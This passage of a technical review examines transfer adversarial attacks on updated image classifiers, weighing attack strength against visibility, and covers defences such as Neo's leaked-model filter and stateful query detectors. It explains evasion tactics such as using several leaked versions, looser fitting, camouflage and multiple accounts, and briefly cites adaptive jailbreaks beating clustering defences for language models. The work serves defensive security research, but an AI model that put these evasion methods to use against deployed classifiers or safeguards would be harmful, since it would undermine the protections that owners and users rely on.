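| Plain replacement | 2.9% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| PCT | 1.3% | 16.0% | 20.8% |
| PCT with adversarial images | 1.7% | 7.1% | 2.5% |
| RCAT | 1.9% | 4.7% | 1.9% |

PCT reduced mistakes on clean images the most but removed much of the model's robustness, so an owner who checked only for reversals on clean images would choose the worst method for security. RCAT avoided this, but its gains against attacks were small. Its average improvement on CIFAR-10 was 0.2 points, which could be chance because sampling error on a single update is about half a point. The ImageNet result is more convincing because RCAT lowered the rate in all four updates. When Angioni and colleagues applied those updates one after another, each RCAT update still exposed between 1.6% and 2.0% of images that its predecessor had protected.

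## How much stealth does a stronger attack cost?

An attacker can push an input well past the old model's decision boundary to make it more likely to fool an updated model, but this makes the change easier for people to notice. Software can also detect changes that people miss.

### Crossing the boundary with room to spare

The Carlini–Wagner attack has a setting for this precaution. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wanted the smallest change $\delta$ that makes a network give a chosen wrong label $t$. The requirement that the label be $t$ is all or nothing, so a gradient can't guide the search towards it. They replaced it with a penalty $g$ that shrinks gradually as the input approaches the goal, and minimised

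$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \, g(x+\delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $Z_i(x')$ is the network's raw score for label $i$, before it turns the scores into probabilities. The first term is the squared Euclidean size of the change. The second is the highest score among the other labels minus the target label's score, and it stops falling once the target leads by $\kappa$. The constant $c$ balances the two terms, and the attack searches for the smallest $c$ at which it succeeds.

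Suppose a picture scores 8 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", and the attacker wants "dog". The penalty starts at 5. With $\kappa = 0$, it reaches its lowest value once the two scores are equal. Any further change would add to the first term without reducing the penalty, so the attack stops almost exactly on the boundary. With $\kappa = 20$, the attack continues until "dog" leads by 20.

In 2016 Carlini and Wagner tested whether this extra confidence helps an input transfer. They trained two networks to read handwritten digits, each on half of the training images, then built inputs to fool one and tried them on the other. The success rate on the second network rose about linearly as $\kappa$ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%.

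They repeated the test against a network protected by defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened probabilities that an earlier network produced. The defense's inventors had reported that it cut attacks' success rate from 95% to 0.5%. Inputs built on the ordinary network still fooled the distilled one, but the attacker needed $\kappa = 40$ to reach a 100% success rate.

The effect of a given $\kappa$ depends on the source model. The distilled digit network's raw scores were about 80 times as large as the ordinary network's, so a lead of 20 that is overwhelming on the ordinary network would be trivial on the distilled one. An attacker who moves to a new source model has to find a suitable $\kappa$ again.

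### How far is far enough?

An attacker who wants to be more certain of fooling the next model needs a larger change. Suppose that, in the direction of the change, the next model's boundary lies on average 4 units from the original input, and that this distance varies between possible models according to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A change of 4 units then has a 50% chance of crossing the boundary, and a change of 5.3 units has a 90% chance.

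If each further update adds an independent shift of the same size, the standard deviation after $k$ updates is $\sqrt{k}$. The change needed for a chance $p$ of success is

$$4 + z_p \sqrt{k},$$

where $z_p$ comes from the normal distribution and equals 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%.

| Chance of success | After 1 update | After 4 updates | After 9 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
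| 90% | 5.3 | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| 99% | 6.3 | 8.7 | 11.0 |

An attacker who accepts a 50% chance of success doesn't have to give up more stealth as the model is updated. Near-certain success requires giving up a lot of stealth, and more the older the source model is. Raising the chance from 90% to 99% means giving up about 1 more unit of stealth after one update, but about 3 more after nine.

The shifts can add up if the owner keeps training the same network. If the owner instead retrains from new random values each time, with the same design and data, each version varies independently around the same average position. The attacker then needs 5.3 units for a 90% chance of success, no matter how many versions have passed.

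The direction of the attacker's change matters as well as its size. If the change points at an angle $\theta$ to the shortest route across the boundary, the distances above grow by a factor of $1/\cos\theta$. With $\cos\theta = 0.8$, a 90% chance after one update takes 5.3/0.8 = 6.6 units, as much as a perfectly aimed attack needs after four updates. An attacker can therefore gain strength by making a larger, more visible change, or by finding a better direction without making the change more visible.

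### The price in visible distortion

An attacker with full access to a model needs to give up almost no stealth. Carlini and Wagner could make a large ImageNet network give any label they chose by changing only the last bit of each pixel value. This is a change of one brightness step, compared with the 16 common in transfer tests.

In *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Yan and Tan (2019) measured how well nearly invisible changes transfer between models. Their defense was meant for driver-assistance systems. A car could train its own new networks while its computer was idle, so an attacker who had extracted the factory model would no longer know the one in use.

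The Carlini–Wagner attack, run with $\kappa = 0$ on one network, produced inputs that all fooled that network. Given the same inputs, a newly trained network of the same design mislabelled 6.7% of the handwritten digits, 17.3% of the CIFAR-10 photographs and 7.2% of the German road signs. Some of the CIFAR-10 errors may not be due to the attack, since the original network mislabelled about 20% of unaltered photographs in a separate check.

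Song and colleagues then trained 20 new networks for each dataset. About half of the inputs fooled none of the 20. If every input had the same 10% chance of fooling each network, only about one in eight would have fooled none, so the inputs must have differed considerably in strength even at the same $\kappa$. When a new network made a mistake, it tended to give a wrong label other than the one the attacker wanted.

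Training a new network from scratch was safer than modifying the old one. Song and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the old network's parameters and training briefly from there, which took as little as a quarter of the training time. Attacks transferred better to these networks, perhaps because they stay closer to the original.

Raising $\kappa$ made attacks succeed more often, but it also made the changes visible. On CIFAR-10, the success rate rose with the Euclidean size of the change. On the digits, $\kappa = 45$ produced clear distortions, and $\kappa = 95$ sometimes erased the digit or replaced it with random shapes. An image altered that much is hardly an adversarial example, because a person couldn't give it the original label either. An attacker would have little reason to go that far, since Carlini and Wagner achieved near-certain transfer with $\kappa = 20$ on digit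 networks of the same design.

*TREND* (2020) found the same pattern when it compared several attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack with $\kappa = 0$ and DeepFool both transferred worse than PGD. Both look for the smallest change that will fool a network, and they tend to produce inputs that only just fool that particular network. Increasing $\kappa$ to 30 improved the Carlini–Wagner attack's transfer, but it also increased the Euclidean size of the change and the largest change to any single pixel.

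For attacks with a fixed budget, *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) gives a rough estimate of how much stealth is lost as strength increases. It measured visibility by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast in two images and equals 1 if they are identical. The estimate is for a conventional attack built on a ResNet and tested on a DenseNet.

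| Budget | Success rate | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 5% | 0.86 |
| 8/255 | 15% | 0.79 |
| 16/255 | 43% | 0.60 |

Over this range, the attack's success rate rose by roughly 1.5 percentage points for each 0.01 drop in SSIM, but this trade-off applies only to that attack. A different method, which altered an internal representation of the image instead of its pixels directly, succeeded 100% of the time at an SSIM of 0.78. The conventional attack succeeded only 15% of the time at almost the same SSIM.

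### Same budget or same success?

Whether stronger attacks are more visible depends on what the comparison holds fixed. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 23 transfer attacks at the same perturbation budget of 16/255, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs and five measures of visibility. Almost all the attacks were more visible than plain PGD, and most of them also transferred better. With a ResNet as the source model, 21% of PGD's images fooled a vision transformer, compared with 82% for an attack that uses a trained image generator.

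Attacks with the same budget can produce very different pictures because the budget limits only the largest change to any pixel. One attack may change a few pixels by the full 16 steps and most others by much less, while another changes nearly all of them by the full amount. Zhao and colleagues therefore object that most papers compare attacks only by their success under a shared budget.

Dai, Zhang and colleagues, in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, accept that stronger attacks look worse at a shared budget, but argue that the comparison is unfair because a strong attack doesn't need the whole budget. They varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 and compared attacks at the budgets where the attacks succeeded equally often.

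The table shows the usual comparison, with every attack at 16/255 on 1,000 images. The third column gives the typical change per pixel in brightness steps, calculated from the published signal-to-noise ratios. LPIPS compares a neural network's internal representations of the original and altered images, NIQE rates how natural the altered image looks by itself, and FID compares the full set of altered images with the full set of originals. Lower scores are better on all three.

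| Attack | Success rate | Typical change | LPIPS | NIQE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32% | 9.5 | 0.155 | 8.3 | 41 |
| MI-FGSM | 43% | 11.5 | 0.289 | 13.1 | 60 |
| DIM | 57% | 11.5 | 0.296 | 10.3 | 76 |
| GRA | 75% | 11.9 | 0.262 | 7.9 | 97 |
| MDCSMEF | 81% | 10.0 | 0.214 | 7.1 | 112 |
| OPS | 96% | 12.5 | 0.293 | 6.8 | 143 |

PGD has the smallest typical change and the best LPIPS, as Zhao and colleagues would expect. The trade-off is much less clear among the other attacks, even at this fixed budget. MDCSMEF succeeds almost twice as often as MI-FGSM, yet changes pixels less and has a better LPIPS. The three strongest attacks also look more natural than PGD, as measured by NIQE.

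FID is the only one of these scores that worsens steadily as attack success rises, but it may not measure what people see. It compares images using the internal features of an Inception network, and a closely related Inception network was among the targets. An attack that transfers well will almost certainly disturb those features, whether or not a person notices a change in the image.

At equal success rates, however, stronger attacks need smaller perturbation budgets. To reach about 50% success, MI-FGSM needs a budget of 22/255, while MDCSMEF needs only 6/255. Dai and colleagues also report that the stronger attacks match PGD's 32% success rate at budgets much smaller than 16/255, and that they score better on visibility at those budgets.

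Both findings can hold because a larger share of a stronger attack's change points towards the target's boundary. Suppose the boundary is 4 units away, and $\cos\theta$ is 0.25 for a weak attack and 0.5 for a strong one. With 16 units of change each, the weak attack moves 4 units towards the boundary and just reaches it, while the strong one moves 8 units and passes well beyond it. The strong attack may also look worse at 16 units if it drives more pixels to the limit, but it needs only 8 units to reach the boundary, half as many as the weak attack.

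Any given attack still becomes less stealthy as it gets stronger. Raising MI-FGSM's success rate from 43% to 50% required increasing its budget from 16 to 22 steps. A better attack succeeds more often at the same level of stealth, but it has the same trade-off. An attacker should therefore look for a better method before making the changes larger.

Dai and colleagues average success rates over eight networks, one of which is the source, and this raises the averages of weak attacks most. If every attack always fooled the source, PGD's success rate on the other seven networks would be only about 22%, while OPS's would be just over 95%. Including the source has little effect on the comparison at equal success, because two attacks that have the same average and always fool the source must also have the same average on the other seven.

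A more serious doubt is that the attacks may have been too short. Dai and colleagues ran each one for ten steps by default, but Zhao and colleagues found that many attacks had not reached full strength after so few. Longer runs might narrow the gap between attacks.

Neither team tested successive versions of one model. When the source closely resembles the target, even a simple attack may work fairly well, in which case a better method would save less of the budget.

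### Fewer pixels at the limit

Dai and colleagues also tried to improve existing attacks by changing how the attacks use their perturbation budget. An iterated attack tends to push a pixel the same way at every step until the projection stops it at the limit. Many pixels therefore change by exactly $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, which Dai and colleagues call saturation. Saturation appears as coloured speckles and as ripples along edges.

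They add a penalty on the largest change to the usual aim of raising the source model's loss $J$:

$$\min_{\delta} \; -J(\delta) + \lambda \|\delta\|_\infty, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon.$$

This kind of penalty is awkward to use. Carlini and Wagner had found that it affects only the most-changed pixel, so ordinary gradient descent reduces the change to that pixel, another becomes the most changed, and the process alternates between the two. They avoided this by penalising every change above a threshold and gradually lowering the threshold.

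The newer method keeps a second number $v$ for each pixel, which acts as a counterforce. If $u_t$ is the direction that the original attack would take, each step computes

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon(\delta_t + \alpha u_t - \alpha v_t), \qquad v_{t+1} = \Pi_\lambda\big(v_t + \beta(2\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t)\big).$$

The counterforce builds up on pixels that stay far from their original values. The projection $\Pi_\lambda$ limits the total size of the counterforces to $\lambda$. If the total exceeds $\lambda$, the projection reduces each counterforce by the same amount and sets any that would change sign to zero. Suppose three pixels have counterforces of 10, 10 and 4, and $\lambda$ is 12. Subtracting 4 from each leaves 6, 6 and 0, which add up to 12. The next step pulls only the first two pixels back towards their original values.

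With the penalty, MI-FGSM's typical change per pixel fell from 11.5 to 8.6 steps and its LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198, while its success rate rose slightly, from 42.9% to 44.2%. Averaged over seven attacks, LPIPS improved by 17% and NIQE by 14%. In most results at least one pixel still reached the limit, so the largest change stayed the same. Dai and colleagues think the improvement comes from having fewer pixels at the limit.

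When Dai and colleagues lowered the budget of plain MI-FGSM until its changes were about as hard to see as the penalised version's, it succeeded less often than the penalised version. Penalising the Euclidean size of the change instead gave almost the same success rate but a worse LPIPS of 0.258.

The choice of attack still mattered more than the penalty. To reach about 50% success, MI-FGSM needed a budget of 22 steps without the penalty and 20 with it, while MDCSMEF needed 6 in both cases.

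A strong attack combined with the penalty also beat methods designed for stealth. In tests with a vision transformer as the source, OPS with the penalty had an LPIPS of 0.042 at about 63% success, compared with 0.156 for the best of three specialised methods.

These gains are probably somewhat overstated. Dai and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty separately for each attack to get the best visibility scores on the same 1,000 images they used to report their results. The improvement also shrank when they switched from the ResNet source to the vision transformer, with LPIPS falling by about 7% over three attacks. They relied on automatic scores and say that studies with people are the natural next step.

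### What people notice

A small survey in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (2023) supports the idea that a stronger attack can also be harder to see. The survey used ten photographs, each shown in its original form and as altered by two attacks, PGD and Diff-PGD. Diff-PGD uses a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to keep the altered picture realistic. In 87 responses, people found the Diff-PGD images more realistic than the PGD images. In separate tests, the Diff-PGD images also transferred better to other models.

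In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study with 346 participants. Each rated 50 original and 50 altered photographs from −2, "definitely modified", to +2, "definitely real". Three of the six attacks changed colours and three used diffusion models. None limited the change per pixel, so the results don't directly measure how easily people notice noise limited to 16/255.

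All six attacks were built on an adversarially trained ResNet. The table shows how often they fooled it, how often the successful images also fooled an ordinary vision transformer, and how people rated those images.

| Attack | Type | Fooled the source | Also fooled the transformer | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8% | 9% | −0.52 |
| SemAdv | Colour | 14% | 5% | −1.06 |
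| ACA | Diffusion | 43% | 65% | −1.16 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45% | 29% | −1.39 |
| cAdv | Colour | 31% | 12% | −1.67 |
| NCF | Colour | 92% | 8% | −1.69 |

The original photographs averaged between 0.59 and 1.03, depending on which attack's images appeared alongside them. Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible if its average was within 0.2 of the originals, a margin they based on how much the originals' average varied across the first three experiments. No attack came close to meeting this standard, although earlier papers had described such attacks as imperceptible. The robust source model may partly explain this, because an attack has to make larger changes to fool it.

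Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success against the source model did not correlate with its visibility, but their figures look less clear. The least visible attack succeeded least often, the most visible one succeeded most often, and the rank correlation between success and visibility is about 0.83. Six attacks are too few to settle whether the two are related.

By contrast, an attack's visibility had little relation to how well it transferred to the vision transformer (the rank correlation is only about 0.09). ACA transferred by far the best while being less visible than three of the others, and NCF was the most visible but rarely transferred. However, ACA produces practically a new picture that only vaguely resembles the original. The participants did not see the two side by side, and someone who had the original would notice the difference at once.

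For each attack, Fazlija and colleagues also counted how many of four ordinary networks each image fooled and compared that count with the image's realism rating. A negative correlation would mean that images that fooled more networks looked less real.

| Attack | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| cAdv | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| SemAdv | 0.06 | −0.04 to 0.16 |
| NCF | −0.03 | −0.07 to 0.02 |
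| AdvPP | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.07 |
| ACA | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.01 |
| DiffAttack | −0.16 | −0.21 to −0.10 |

For three attacks the interval includes zero, and the direction of the link varies among the other three. Even for DiffAttack, where the link is strongest, it accounts for less than 3% of the variation in rank. So an attacker who selects the images that fooled the most old models would probably not get much more conspicuous images.

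The true correlations could be stronger than these figures, because many images had few ratings, and the resulting noise pushes a correlation towards zero. For NCF, DiffAttack and ACA, the number of participants works out at only about two ratings per image. The test also compared only images made with the same settings, without varying the size of the change, so it is compatible with the finding that raising $\kappa$ or the budget makes an attack both stronger and easier to see.

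The study also casts doubt on the automatic scores that other researchers rely on. Fazlija and colleagues compared human ratings with 15 measures that score an altered image against its original. The best overall, TOPIQ, had a rank correlation with the ratings of 0.46 for SemAdv and 0.27 for DiffAttack, but below 0.15 for the other four attacks. SSIM had the lowest correlation for SemAdv, at 0.07. Scores that compare whole sets of images did even worse as a group, and their combined ranking put NCF first even though people found it the least convincing.

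*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023), which introduced DiffAttack, had also relied on such a score, FID. In the paper's tests, a rival attack called PerC-AL always had the best FID but transferred poorly, while DiffAttack transferred best. These results suggest a trade-off between strength and stealth, though FID can't show that people would have seen a difference.

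Automatic scores may work better for small pixel changes than for the colour and diffusion edits that Fazlija and colleagues tested. The advantage that Dai and colleagues found at equal success also appears on most of their measures, so a flaw in any one score is less likely to explain it. But several of those measures rely on neural networks, which an attack can disturb without making the image look different to a person.

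Replacing the participants with a vision-language model didn't solve the problem. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, agreed with people that four of the attacks were easy to spot. But it rated AdvPP's images +0.50 on average, on the "real" side of the scale, while people had rated them −0.52.

Another test by Fazlija and colleagues resembles the situation of a careful attacker facing an unknown successor model. Their attack builds each image using several source models, tests it on other held-back models, and keeps the smallest change that fools those. Only 108 of 2,966 images (3.6%) fooled the adversarially trained ResNet, which the attack had no access to. People rated those images −0.52 on average, compared with 0.49 for the originals, so even the few that worked looked altered.

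## What gives an attack built on older models away?

When an attacker builds an image using retired models, without seeing the new one, the owner, who still has the retired models, can check whether the image fits one of them suspiciously well. Shan and colleagues built this check into Neo, a system for owners whose models have leaked. Failed attempts can also expose an attacker, because the owner can log and link them.

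### An input that fits too well

PGD keeps adjusting an image until the source model gives the wrong label a probability close to 100%. In the Neo tests, a leaked model gave its predicted label a probability of 100% on over 97% of PGD inputs. The replacement model has a slightly different loss surface, so even when it predicts the same wrong label, it usually gives that label a lower probability. An ordinary photograph wasn't optimised on either model, so both should give its label about the same probability.

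After the $i$-th leak, the owner deploys version $F_{i+1}$ and keeps all the leaked versions as a filter. Each incoming image $x$ goes through these steps:

1. The new version labels the image. Call this label $y_t$.
2. The filter computes the loss $\ell$ of every version, old and new, for that same label. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that a version gives to $y_t$.
3. The filter subtracts each old version's loss from the new version's loss and keeps the largest difference:

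$$\Delta_{\max}(x) = \max_{j = 1, \dots, i} \big[\ell(F_{i+1}(x), y_t) - \ell(F_j(x), y_t)\big].$$

4. If $\Delta_{\max}$ reaches a threshold, the filter blocks the image. The owner sets the threshold on ordinary images, for instance so that 5% of them exceed it.

Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the old model gives "dog" a probability of 99.9% and the new model gives it 40%, still the highest of any label. The losses for "dog" are 0.001 and 0.916, a difference of about 0.92. For a real photograph of a dog, the probabilities might be 97% and 95%, and the difference in loss only 0.02. On CIFAR-10, the differences in loss for ordinary images centred on zero and stayed below 0.5.

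If the new model correctly labels the image "cat", the filter lets it through, because the old model has the higher loss for that label. The owner could still notice that the two models disagree, but updates also change the labels of some ordinary images, so a single disagreement is weak evidence of an attack.

After one version of a model leaked, an average of 86.6% of attacks fooled the next version if it had no filter. With a 5% false-positive rate, the filter caught at least 99.3% of adversarial inputs in every combination of four image tasks and three attacks. At a 1% false-positive rate, it still caught at least 98.9%.

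### A lower bound on the difference

Shan and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the loss difference, under strong assumptions. Near the altered image, they treat both models as straight lines with the same slope but different intercepts, and they use squared error as the loss. Let $r$ be the old model's error with respect to the attacker's label. The attacker has reduced the squared error to at most $\gamma$, so $r$ lies between $-\sqrt{\gamma}$ and $\sqrt{\gamma}$. If the intercepts differ by $D$, the new model's error is $r - D$, and the loss difference is

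$$(r-D)^2 - r^2 = D^2 - 2Dr \geq D(D - 2\sqrt{\gamma}).$$

If $r$ is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, the difference exceeds the following value with probability $p$:

$$T = D(D + 2\sqrt{\gamma} - 4\sqrt{\gamma}\,p).$$

With $\gamma = 1$ and $D = 4$, the difference is always at least 8 and has a 95% chance of exceeding 8.8. With $D = 1.5$, the guaranteed minimum is −0.75, which is useless for detection. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the versions differ enough relative to how tightly the attacker has fitted the old one. An attacker can weaken it by fitting the old model more loosely, but this makes the input less likely to fool the new model.

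The theorem also states that an attack cannot transfer if $D > \sqrt{\gamma'} - \sqrt{\gamma}$, where $\gamma'$ is the largest loss at which the new model still gives the attacker's label. This is too strong, because with $\gamma = 1$, $\gamma' = 25$ and $D = 5$, an input with $r = 1$ has a loss of 16 on the new model and still transfers. Transfer becomes impossible only when $D$ exceeds $\sqrt{\gamma'} + \sqrt{\gamma}$, which is 6 here. The mistake doesn't affect the lower bound. However, real networks are not parallel straight lines, so the theorem helps explain why the filter can work but doesn't guarantee any catch rate.

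### How many leaks can an owner survive?

Shan and colleagues measure protection against repeated theft by the number of breaches recoverable (NBR), which is how many times a model can leak before attacks built on all the leaked versions succeed more than 20% of the time against the next one. They chose 20% partly because an attacker then needs about five attempts per success, and partly because classifiers for some tasks misclassify nearly 20% of ordinary images. The attacks are targeted, and the filter runs at a 5% false-positive rate.

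For comparison, they adapted TRS and cross-training, which train several models together so that an attack on one should not fool the others. The owner deploys these models one at a time. TRS makes the models' gradients differ and smooths their losses, while cross-training trains each model on attacks built on the others. The table gives the range of average NBR across PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and its variant EAD.

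| Method | CIFAR-10 | Skin lesions | Faces | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRS | 0.4–0.7 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.5–0.7 | 0.1–0.4 |
| Cross-training | 1.4–1.7 | 1.2–1.5 | 1.1–1.5 | 0.2–0.7 |
| Cross-training with varied designs | 1.1–1.3 | 1.2–1.7 | 1.4–1.8 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Neo | 7.1–9.1 | 7.5–9.8 | 7.9–10.9 | 7.5–9.7 |

Neo survived roughly 7 to 10 leaks. The paper reports that the adapted ensemble methods survived fewer than one, but TRS is the only one whose results support this on all four tasks. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because Neo has an input filter and the ensemble methods don't.

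Much of Neo's protection depends on tolerating false positives. Against PGD, an owner who accepted none could recover from only about four leaks, compared with about seven at a 4% false-positive rate. The filter also has to run every leaked version on every input, which after seven leaks raised the processing time for an ImageNet picture from 13 to 91 milliseconds on a single graphics card. The old versions sit on the same server as the new one, so a thief who breaks in once gets all of them.

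Shan and colleagues tested seven attacks designed to get around the filter. Some fitted the leaked models less closely, which lowered Neo's NBR by at most 1. In one of these attacks, fewer than 36% of the inputs fooled the new model, and 37% of those got past the filter, so at most 13% of all inputs did both. Other attacks altered the leaked models to try to imitate a future version. These usually lowered the NBR more, by up to 1.7, and in the worst case brought it down to 5.4 on CIFAR-10. Stronger adaptive attacks may well exist, as Shan and colleagues acknowledge.

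### The filter and the eight versions

Ding and colleagues added Neo's filter to their sequence of eight CIFAR-10 versions. The table shows how often the submitted inputs still succeeded.

| Version attacked | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled at least one earlier version | 1% | 7% | 10% | 20% | 25% | 25% | 22% |
| Fooled every earlier version | 2% | 6% | 10% | 21% | 25% | 27% | 28% |

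Against version 8, the filter cut the basic attacker's success rate from 75% to 22% and the cautious attacker's from 84% to 28%. The cautious attacker still did better, though its lead shrank from 9 points to 6.

These figures are less favourable than those of Shan and colleagues, who reported that Neo could recover from seven leaks on the same dataset. By the 20% standard, the sequence would have survived only about four, since the basic attacker succeeded 25% of the time against version 6. When Ding and colleagues built the versions by Neo's method, 56% of attacks on version 8 got past the filter. Neo may have done better in the original study because its versions differed more from each other. Shan and colleagues added version-specific training data to every class, while Ding and colleagues added it to only one. When Ding and colleagues added it to three classes, the rate fell from 56%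 to 49%. Differences in the attacks or the filter's settings could also have contributed.

### Does fooling more old models make an input easier to catch?

The evidence suggests that attacks built on several leaked versions at once are harder for the filter to catch than attacks built on one. As the number of leaked versions rose from one to seven, the typical $\Delta_{\max}$ of PGD inputs on CIFAR-10 fell from 1.62 to 0.60, and the filter's catch rate fell from 99.8% to 81%. One might expect the opposite, because the filter looks for the old version that the input fits best, and an input that fools seven versions gives it seven chances to find a close fit.

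An attack that works on seven versions of a model has to exploit something they share, and the eighth version probably shares it too. Suppose one input gets a probability of 99.9% for the wrong label from a single old model and 40% from the new one, as in the cat example. Another input gets 95% from each of seven old models and 80% from the new one. The second input is stronger against the new model. It is also harder to detect, because its loss difference is only about 0.17, compared with 0.92 for the first.

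Selection alone seems to make little difference. Against version 8, the filter stopped about 71% of the basic attacker's otherwise successful inputs and 67% of the cautious attacker's. Chance could explain that gap, and the two shares were also similar against most earlier versions.

A stronger attack on the same old models is easier to detect. Neo's NBR rose when PGD had a larger perturbation budget, and it was higher for the Carlini–Wagner attack than for PGD. A larger budget therefore makes an attack stronger but easier to notice, both by eye and by a detector, whereas an attacker who gains strength by obtaining more old versions can become harder to detect.

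### Failed attempts

Suppose an attacker submits different inputs until one works or the owner notices a failure. If each input has a chance $R$ of working and the owner notices each failure with probability $q$, the attacker's chance of succeeding first is

$$\frac{R}{R + (1-R)q}.$$

The table applies this to three success rates from the eight-version experiment, assuming that the attempts are independent.

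| Attack | Success per input | Owner notices 10% of failures | 50% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2, no filter | 7% | 43% | 13% | 7% |
| Version 8, cautious attacker, filter | 28% | 80% | 44% | 28% |
| Version 8, cautious attacker, no filter | 84% | 98% | 91% | 84% |

Testing inputs offline helps because it raises $R$ without adding anything to the owner's logs. A query attack must test its inputs on the target. If the target returns only labels, the attack may need tens of thousands of very similar inputs, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026).

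Defenders can link such queries in several ways. An early method compared images sent from the same account, but attackers could evade it by using several accounts. Blacklight, a detector from 2022, searches the queries of all users. It converts short stretches of each image into hashes (compact codes) and flags the image if enough of them match earlier ones. Another method looks for accounts that send many images on which the classifier is almost undecided between two labels. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) links queries into a graph and examines the graph's structure, and reports that this method is more robust than Blacklight.

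Checking only for similar images causes false alarms, because consecutive frames from a security camera also look alike. Lee and colleagues therefore also check, once they have grouped at least 15 similar images, whether the classifier's probability for the first image's label follows a trend. In a query attack, each image builds on the classifier's earlier answers, so the probability tends to follow a trend, while in camera footage it should vary without one.

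This method found nearly all the queries from five query attacks, and wrongly flagged none of the harmless images on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. With its default settings, Blacklight wrongly flagged 31% on CIFAR-10 and 42% on ImageNet. Tuning Blacklight removed these errors but reduced the share of attack queries it found to 67% and 54%. On average, the new method recognised an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, long before most label-only attacks would finish.

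In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found that linking similar queries to a language model cut the success rates of two iterative attacks from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%. However, attackers who adapted to this defence succeeded up to 100% of the time.

None of this helps much against an attacker who tests only on old models. The attacker in *Defense That Attacks* sends the target no queries while building an input. If the attacker then submits each altered photograph only once, there is no series of similar images to find. Lee and colleagues leave transfer attacks out of their tests.

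The owner could instead link submissions by how well they fit the retired models. A single alarm from Neo's filter is weak evidence of an attack, because at a 5% false alarm rate, a service that receives a million images a day from honest users would get 50,000 false alarms. But an honest user who sends 20 images should set off about one alarm, while a cautious attacker who sends 20 to version 8 would set off about 11, since the filter blocks roughly 56% of that attacker's submissions. Counting alarms per account would expose this attacker quickly, though not one who uses a new account for every image.

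### Detectors that judge a single input

An owner who lacks the old models, or faces an attacker with unrelated source models, needs a detector that can recognise an altered image by itself. Such detectors do much worse when the attacker knows how they work. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested a second network that judges whether the classifier's label is plausible. The attacker had full access to both networks, and the detector wrongly rejected about 5% of ordinary images.

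The detector caught 39% to 47% of successful attacks, depending on the dataset, when each pixel could change by at most 8/255. Against a Carlini–Wagner-style attack that limited the Euclidean size of the change instead, it caught 62% on one dataset but only 2% to 3% on the other two. Its training had included only attacks with the per-pixel limit. These rates may be lower than an owner would see after an update, because someone who attacks a new version usually knows only the old detector.

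Detectors often look better when tested on attacks that weren't designed to evade them. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports strong results on four kinds of attack absent from the detector's training. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) presents detectors that catch almost all attacks whose changes are small in Euclidean distance but miss some with large perturbation budgets. Neo did better against larger budgets, so the two approaches might work well together.

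Attackers can also try to make their inputs look ordinary to a detector. Zou, Liu and colleagues (*CAA*, 2026) created "camouflaged" images that classifiers tend to label correctly until routine processing inside the target system makes them adversarial. A detector that checked the images before this processing missed 89.2% of them, about four times its miss rate for the other attacks tested. The changes to the images were about as visible as those from other strong transfer attacks, but more visible than those from attacks designed to be imperceptible.

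At first, adding camouflage barely weakened the attack. In one test, a small amount raised the share of images that passed a check for the correct label from 7.2% to 37.2%, while the success rate after processing fell only from 92.8% to 91.6%. Checking an image in a different form from the one the classifier receives is therefore risky. Neo should be less exposed to this trick if its old and new versions all receive the processed image, but Zou and colleagues did not report a test against it.

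Replacing a model can also break its detector. Many detectors use a classifier's internal signals, and a new network represents the same image differently. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) keep most of the old detector and train a small component that adapts the new network's signals to it. Across three datasets and three network changes, this worked better overall than reusing the old detector unchanged or training a new one from scratch. When very little data was available for the new network, training from scratch remained competitive. Neo avoids the problem because it compares only the versions' output probabilities, but its owner still has to set a new threshold after every leak.

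## Can a defender deploy successive models that do not share weaknesses?

The easiest way to replace a leaked model is to retrain the same network from new random starting values. Nasr and colleagues tested this on Magika, a file-type detector, with 1,130 files, ten for each type it recognises. An attacker who had the target's parameters and changed 10 bytes per file succeeded about 90% of the time. When the attacker had only a copy trained from a different random start, the rate fell to 35%.

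The attacker can make up most of this drop by training more copies. The attack uses the gradient to find the bytes that affect the result most, tries many replacement values for them, keeps the single change that works best, and repeats. With several copies, it averages their losses to look for changes that mislead all of them at once. As the number of copies grew, the success rate approached that of a direct attack.

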